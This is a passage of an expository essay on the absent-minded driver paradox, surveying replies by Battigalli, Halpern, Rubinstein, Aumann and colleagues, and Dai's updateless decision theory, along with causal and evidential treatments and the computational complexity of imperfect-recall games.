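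Battigalli keeps the planning stage and gives the decision maker slightly more control. The decision maker can change his present action and what he will do at any information set that his plan would never have reached. He can't change the rest of the plan because a later self who sees nothing unexpected will assume it is still in force. In the forgotten-advice problem, the decision maker is tempted after left to continue and choose L. But at the later choice he will see the same thing he would have seen after right, so he will choose R as planned and get −6. He does better to stop, so the plan stands. Battigalli says that if the decision maker can tell his later self about the change, the model should include this, which would make it a different problem.

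All optimal strategies also pass Battigalli's test, as do some inferior ones. Every plan takes the driver to his only information set, so for him the test is the same as action-optimality. Piccione and Rubinstein agree that the test suits a team whose members can't communicate well. But they object, using their battlefield story, that an order may get through even if the information behind it can't.

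In his own 1997 commentary, Halpern also assumes a planning stage. Under his test, gt-consistency, the decision maker can replace his whole strategy, but only the first time he reaches an information set. A driver who reconsiders is then sure that he is at the first exit, where p = 2/3 is still the best plan. Piccione and Rubinstein find this hard to make sense of. The driver might reason that if he wants to change his plan, this must be his first chance to do so. But then he should also learn something from not wanting to change it, and they see no reason why a driver who confirms his plan should rule out being at the second exit.

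These approaches all lead the driver to p = 2/3, for different reasons. Lipman describes another approach, in which the strategy the driver picks at an exit applies both now and later, and which leads to p = 4/9. Lipman also objects to the idea that there is "one true way" to model how someone with imperfect recall sees his situation, and Piccione and Rubinstein agree.

### Rubinstein's objections

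In his book, Rubinstein doubts that Proposition 4.4 resolves the paradox. He accepts the mathematics but questions the assumption that the driver can't control his behavior at another exit, which he says no principle of rationality can justify. People can often determine what they will do later. When they can't, he says, the situation amounts to a game with several players, but he sees no reason to assume this in every case.

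He also thinks the assumption has a ridiculous consequence in the password problem, where nothing distinguishes using L twice from using R twice. Someone who settles on the worse password can't justify changing his choice at either step, although he would be better off changing both.

Aumann and colleagues accept that a strategy can pass their test without being optimal. They reply that the driver, being absent-minded, can coordinate his choices only at the planning stage. He picks the best plan then, and once he is on the road he needs only to confirm that he has no reason to depart from it. This also rules out using L twice, because nobody would plan to do that.

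Piccione and Rubinstein reply that these assumptions are possible and even plausible, but see "no compelling reasons" to treat them as the only way to understand such a problem. Aumann and colleagues had dismissed control over the choice at another exit as a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein ask what mysterious process would convince the driver that a change he makes now is an isolated event and not evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances.

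Aumann and colleagues also complained that nobody had described an explicit scenario in which the paradox arises. Piccione and Rubinstein compare this to demanding a real example of the barber in the well-known paradox, who shaves exactly the people who don't shave themselves. A scenario that has to start from assumptions that guarantee consistent behavior can't contain a paradox.

The reply about planning deals with the password, but only by assigning the choice to the planning stage. The test can then confirm a good plan but can't find one. Gilboa's account has no planning stage, so he can't make the same reply and needs another reason for two selves to settle on R.

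The driver's forgetfulness supports Aumann and colleagues better than their point about where he is. If he remembered changing his plan, he would know that he had passed an exit, so the change would have to carry over without his noticing. This could happen if, for example, his car had a device that drew lots for him at every exit, with a dial he could turn but not read. He could then control his later behavior while remaining as forgetful as before, and the temptation to switch to 1/3 would return. Whether he has such a device is a fact about his situation, not about how rational he is, and Rubinstein seems to be right on that point.

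Rubinstein is more critical of the one-visit assumption in the book than he and Piccione were in their 1997 article. There they say that the inconsistency "evaporates" within the modified approach, and that the value of this resolution depends on whether the approach is appropriate. They compare the assumption that the driver takes his behavior at any later visit as fixed with the assumption that he expects to repeat whatever rule he adopts now. They find that both have some intuitive appeal and that neither is "universally valid".

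In the book, Rubinstein leaves out this balanced verdict and gives his own view of a single player, who at any one time should regard his present and future actions as under his control and other players' actions as beyond his influence. A driver who sees himself this way will again want to replace 2/3 with 1/3 when he reaches an exit, and Rubinstein does not resolve this conflict.

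## Should one choose a policy in advance or an act at each intersection?

The driver could also use policy selection, which means choosing a whole rule of behavior by its value at the planning stage and then following it without reassessing it. He would continue with probability 2/3 at every exit, whatever he might calculate when he gets there.

In their 1997 article, Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the planning-optimal strategy "obviously the normative rule of behavior". They then say they have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. These remarks are compatible, because one can know what to do at an exit without knowing what is wrong with the calculation that favors a different choice.

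Piccione and Rubinstein briefly mention, but don't develop, one explanation that would let the driver keep his plan. In Leonard Savage's theory, a standard foundation for maximizing expected payoff, a state of the world doesn't depend on what the person does. "Being at the second intersection" is not a state in this sense, since the driver gets there only if he continued at the first. One could therefore deny that he should maximize expected payoff over such possibilities.

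### Following the plan without asking where one is

Wei Dai defended a similar position in a 2009 post on the online forum LessWrong. Under updateless decision theory, which Dai proposed, an agent finds the rule with the highest value as judged in advance and acts on it, instead of first revising his beliefs based on what he sees and then looking for the best act. Dai treats the driver's way of deciding as a single function that runs at both exits, each time with a new random input. The average payoff is highest if the function returns "exit" for a third of its possible inputs.

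The driver can work out his policy at an exit as well as in the bar, and he will get p = 2/3 each time he maximizes 4p − 3p². Dai asks why Aumann and colleagues didn't simply let the driver remember or recompute this plan, and points out that they never argue against doing so. Their action-optimality is more complicated, still requires a probability of being at the first exit, and can allow several strategies, or none if the driver can't randomize.

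Aumann and colleagues agree with Dai about what the driver should do if he has a coin. Dai guesses that they were looking for a theory of rationality for humans, who might find the updateless solution "too alien", whereas an AI could modify itself to use any decision theory.

The drawback of this approach is that it doesn't use the probability of being at the first exit. One participant in the discussion of Dai's post wrote that the theory works but "epistemically it doesn't seem very satisfying". Another argued that there is no such probability, because on some trips the driver reaches both exits, so "I'm at the first exit and not the second" is neither true nor false of the trip as a whole.

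This seems hasty, since the statement is true or false at each visit and the driver can bet on it. But he can bet sensibly without having a belief about it. Suppose that at every exit he is offered a bet that pays him $1 if he is at the first exit and loses him $1.40 if he is at the second. If he continues with probability 2/3, a policy of accepting is worth 1 − (2/3)(1.40), or about 7 cents per trip. With a consistent belief of 0.6 that he is at the first exit, accepting is worth 0.6 − 0.4(1.40), or 4 cents per exit. He passes 5/3 exits per trip on average, so 4 cents per exit is also about 7 cents per trip. For any such bet that doesn't affect his route, evaluating the policy and using the belief lead to the same decision.

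### Two ways to combine beliefs with the plan

One can also give the driver beliefs about where he is and still endorse the plan. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* describes two ways to do this, each combining a rule for forming beliefs with a view of what the driver's choice at one exit implies about his choice at the other.

The first uses causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes. The driver's choice at one exit doesn't cause his choice at the other, so he holds the other choice fixed. Together with consistent beliefs, this gives the modified multiselves test. The paper calls consistent beliefs "generalized thirding", after the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember an earlier awakening. "Thirders" think that when she wakes, she should assign heads a probability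 of 1/3, and "halvers" think she should assign it 1/2.

The second uses evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what one would expect on learning that one had chosen it. If the driver continues with probability q at this exit, he infers that he does the same at any other exit. The matching rule for beliefs is "generalized double halving", the paper's name for Z-consistency. Because the driver was certain to reach an exit, this rule gives his three possible complete trips the same probabilities they had in the bar. His expected payoff from using q is therefore still 4q − 3q².

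This also works without a coin. Leaving now would mean leaving at the first opportunity, which gives the driver a payoff of 0. Continuing gives him 1, so he keeps to his plan.

The evidential approach also protects him from the losing bet that Piccione and Rubinstein used against Z-consistency. If he treats accepting the bet once as evidence that he accepts it at every visit, he expects to lose 45 cents, since 0.5(1.10) − 0.5(2) = −0.45, and he refuses.

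However, the beliefs and the decision theory have to match. For each combination, the table gives the driver's probability of continuing and its expected payoff at the planning stage.

| Beliefs | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized thirding | p = 2/3, worth 1.33 | p ≈ 0.53, worth 1.28 |
| Generalized double halving | p ≈ 0.74, worth 1.32 | p = 2/3, worth 1.33 |

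The combination that gives 0.53 is Milano and Perea's solution. A commenter on Dai's post explained that the solution falls short of the best plan because it counts a trip through both exits twice, although the driver gets only one payoff for it.

A causal decision theorist will object that the evidential driver treats his present choice as bearing on what he did at an earlier exit, which he can no longer affect. The evidential approach also doesn't always lead to the best policy, because it lets the decision maker change everything he does at one information set but holds his behavior at the others fixed. It therefore agrees with the causal approach in problems without absent-mindedness, and using the worse password twice still passes the evidential test.

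Every planning-optimal strategy passes the evidential test, and every strategy that passes the evidential test passes the causal one. An example from the same paper shows that neither converse is true. In it, the decision maker can pass through one information set twice, choosing L, C or R each time, and chooses X or Y at another. If l, r and x are the probabilities of L, R and X, his strategy is worth 5lrx + r(1 − x).

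If he always chooses C, and would choose X if given the choice, he gets 0. This passes the causal test because a payoff of 5 requires both L and R, and he can change only one choice. It fails the evidential test because he could switch to choosing L and R with probability 1/2 each, for an expected payoff of 5/4. Choosing R and then Y gives him only 1 but passes both tests, because he would have to change his behavior at both information sets to do better.

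In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) extend the causal approach to Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave a visible $1,000 behind. They let the agent suspect that he is the predictor's simulation and that his choice will determine what goes into the box. They prove that such beliefs can support the best policy whenever the things that depend on the agent's policy change smoothly with it, but that if those things can change abruptly, no reasonable beliefs of this kind support the best policy in some problems.

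### How hard is it to find the best policy?

The driver can find his best plan with a line of algebra. In general, though, the decision maker has to find the maximum of a polynomial that may have many variables. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that even deciding whether any strategy reaches a given payoff is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. The problem remains NP-hard even with a single information set and a tree only three moves deep.

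Strategies that pass the causal test are easier to find. They are the points where the slope of the expected payoff is not positive in any permitted direction, so one can search for them by repeatedly making small changes that raise the payoff. Finding one to very high precision is thought to be hard in the worst case, but *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that finding one to moderate precision takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

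With a single information set, a strategy passes the evidential test only if it is planning-optimal, so finding one can be as hard as finding the best plan. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games*, finding a strategy that passes the test to moderate precision again takes only polynomial time if the number of actions at each information set is fixed.

The 2023 paper raises the question of whether this is a reason to prefer the causal approach. The point does make the causal test useful for finding candidate strategies, but it is a weaker reason to treat the test as a standard of rationality, because deciding whether any strategy that passes it also reaches a given payoff is again NP-hard.

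Tewolde and colleagues compared search methods on 61 problems, some with more than 20 million points in the tree. Some problems model tests of AI agents that can't tell a simulation from real use, and others are based on tasks like screening blood donors. Gurobi, a commercial solver that looks for a guaranteed best strategy, finished on only 28% of the problems, all of them small.

The other methods looked only for strategies that pass the causal test. Ordinary gradient descent, which follows the slope, converged on 72% of the problems. A version of regret matching, which gives more weight to actions that would have done better so far, converged on 90%. It also matched the best payoff found by any method on 70% of the problems, compared with 44% for gradient descent. A more elaborate gradient method converged on 98% after the researchers tried 27 settings, but it matched the best payoff on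 only 61%.

These methods, which need less computation, also reached the best payoff in the problems tabulated in Tewolde and colleagues' main results for which that payoff is known. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which all of the methods settle on a strategy that can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

### Does the driver remember his policy?

In a section on the "problematics" of the model, Rubinstein raises a difficulty for all these approaches. The driver can form consistent beliefs only if he knows his strategy, and the argument for changing it assumes that he will remember the change. But the model provides no way to specify whether he remembers the strategy or the change.

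Forgetting the plan does no harm if he can work it out again, as Dai suggests. This works for the driver because he has only one best strategy. But suppose both passwords in the password problem paid 2. Using L twice and using R twice would then be equally good, and someone who forgot which he had chosen couldn't find out by repeating the calculation. He would also need a tie-breaking rule that he was sure to apply both times.

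What the driver remembers also affects which policies he can choose from. In one of Rubinstein's exercises, the driver can plan in advance for his probability of leaving to change at random when he reaches an intersection. Rubinstein asks whether the best such plan uses the same probability before and after the change. If the change is permanent and has a 10% chance of occurring at each intersection, the best plan is to continue with probability 0.72 before the change and 0.34 after it. This plan is worth about 1.37, more than the 4/3 from the best plan without a change.

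He gains because the change gives him a little memory. The change has had more chances to occur by the second exit, so he is more likely to be there if it has occurred. The best policy can therefore include switching to a lower probability of continuing, if something keeps the switch in effect.

In Piccione and Rubinstein's test with the computer program, the program keeps any change the driver makes. Suppose it recommends 2/3 and the driver assumes that he confirmed this at any earlier exit. Replacing the recommendation with a fixed probability r then gives him an expected payoff of 1.6 + 1.2r − 1.8r². For every r between 0 and 2/3, this is more than the 1.6 he expects from confirming.

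Someone choosing a policy would compare always confirming the program with always replacing it. If he always replaces it, he does so at the first exit, and the trip is worth 4r − 3r², which is never more than 4/3. So he confirms the program for any value of r.

This favors choosing a policy in advance only if the driver's answers at the two exits must be the same. If he can change the policy now while treating his confirmation of it at an earlier exit as fixed, he is still tempted to change it.

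### The confused driver

Rubinstein also describes a driver whose problem is confusion, a case the usual model handles poorly. The driver wants to get from A to C. He can take a long route that requires no further decisions, or a short, unmarked road on which he has to turn at the second intersection. If he turns too early or misses the turn, he will lose several hours in traffic. He will recognize the first intersection, but at the second he will become confused and think there is a 10% chance that he hasn't passed the first one yet. He would have this doubt only at the second intersection, but he doesn't infer from it that he must be there.

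Ordinary information sets divide the decision points into separate groups, so if a driver at the second intersection can't rule out being at the first, then at the first he can't rule out being at the second. This holds for the absent-minded driver but not for the confused driver. Rubinstein tries to represent the confused driver's reasoning by adding a chance move and extra decision points. The resulting tree has a path with four decisions, although the actual road allows at most three. A strategy in this tree is no longer a plan of action, and Rubinstein says he is "confused about the extent of its effectivity".

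Board's counterexample, in which a planning-optimal strategy is not action-optimal, does not use ordinary information sets either. He also finds that an agent with more information may do worse than one with less.

Raising the confused driver's doubt to 60% shows how both could happen. Suppose reaching C is worth 1 and getting stuck in traffic is worth 0. At A, he knows that he will be in doubt only at the second intersection, so a plan to turn when in doubt will always get him to C. But once he is in doubt, he thinks there is a 60% chance that he is at the first intersection, so turning has only a 40% chance of success. He expects to be alert again afterward, so he thinks continuing has a 60% chance. If he acts on this belief, he continues and misses the turn every time. An absent-minded driver who recognized neither intersection could reach C a quarter of the time by continuing with probability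 1/2 at each.

The confused driver would still turn if his doubt were 10%, but at 60% he could carry out his best plan only by acting against what he believes at the time. Rubinstein notes that people who fear becoming confused often prefer to keep things simple. If this driver expects to act on his beliefs when in doubt, he should take the long route.
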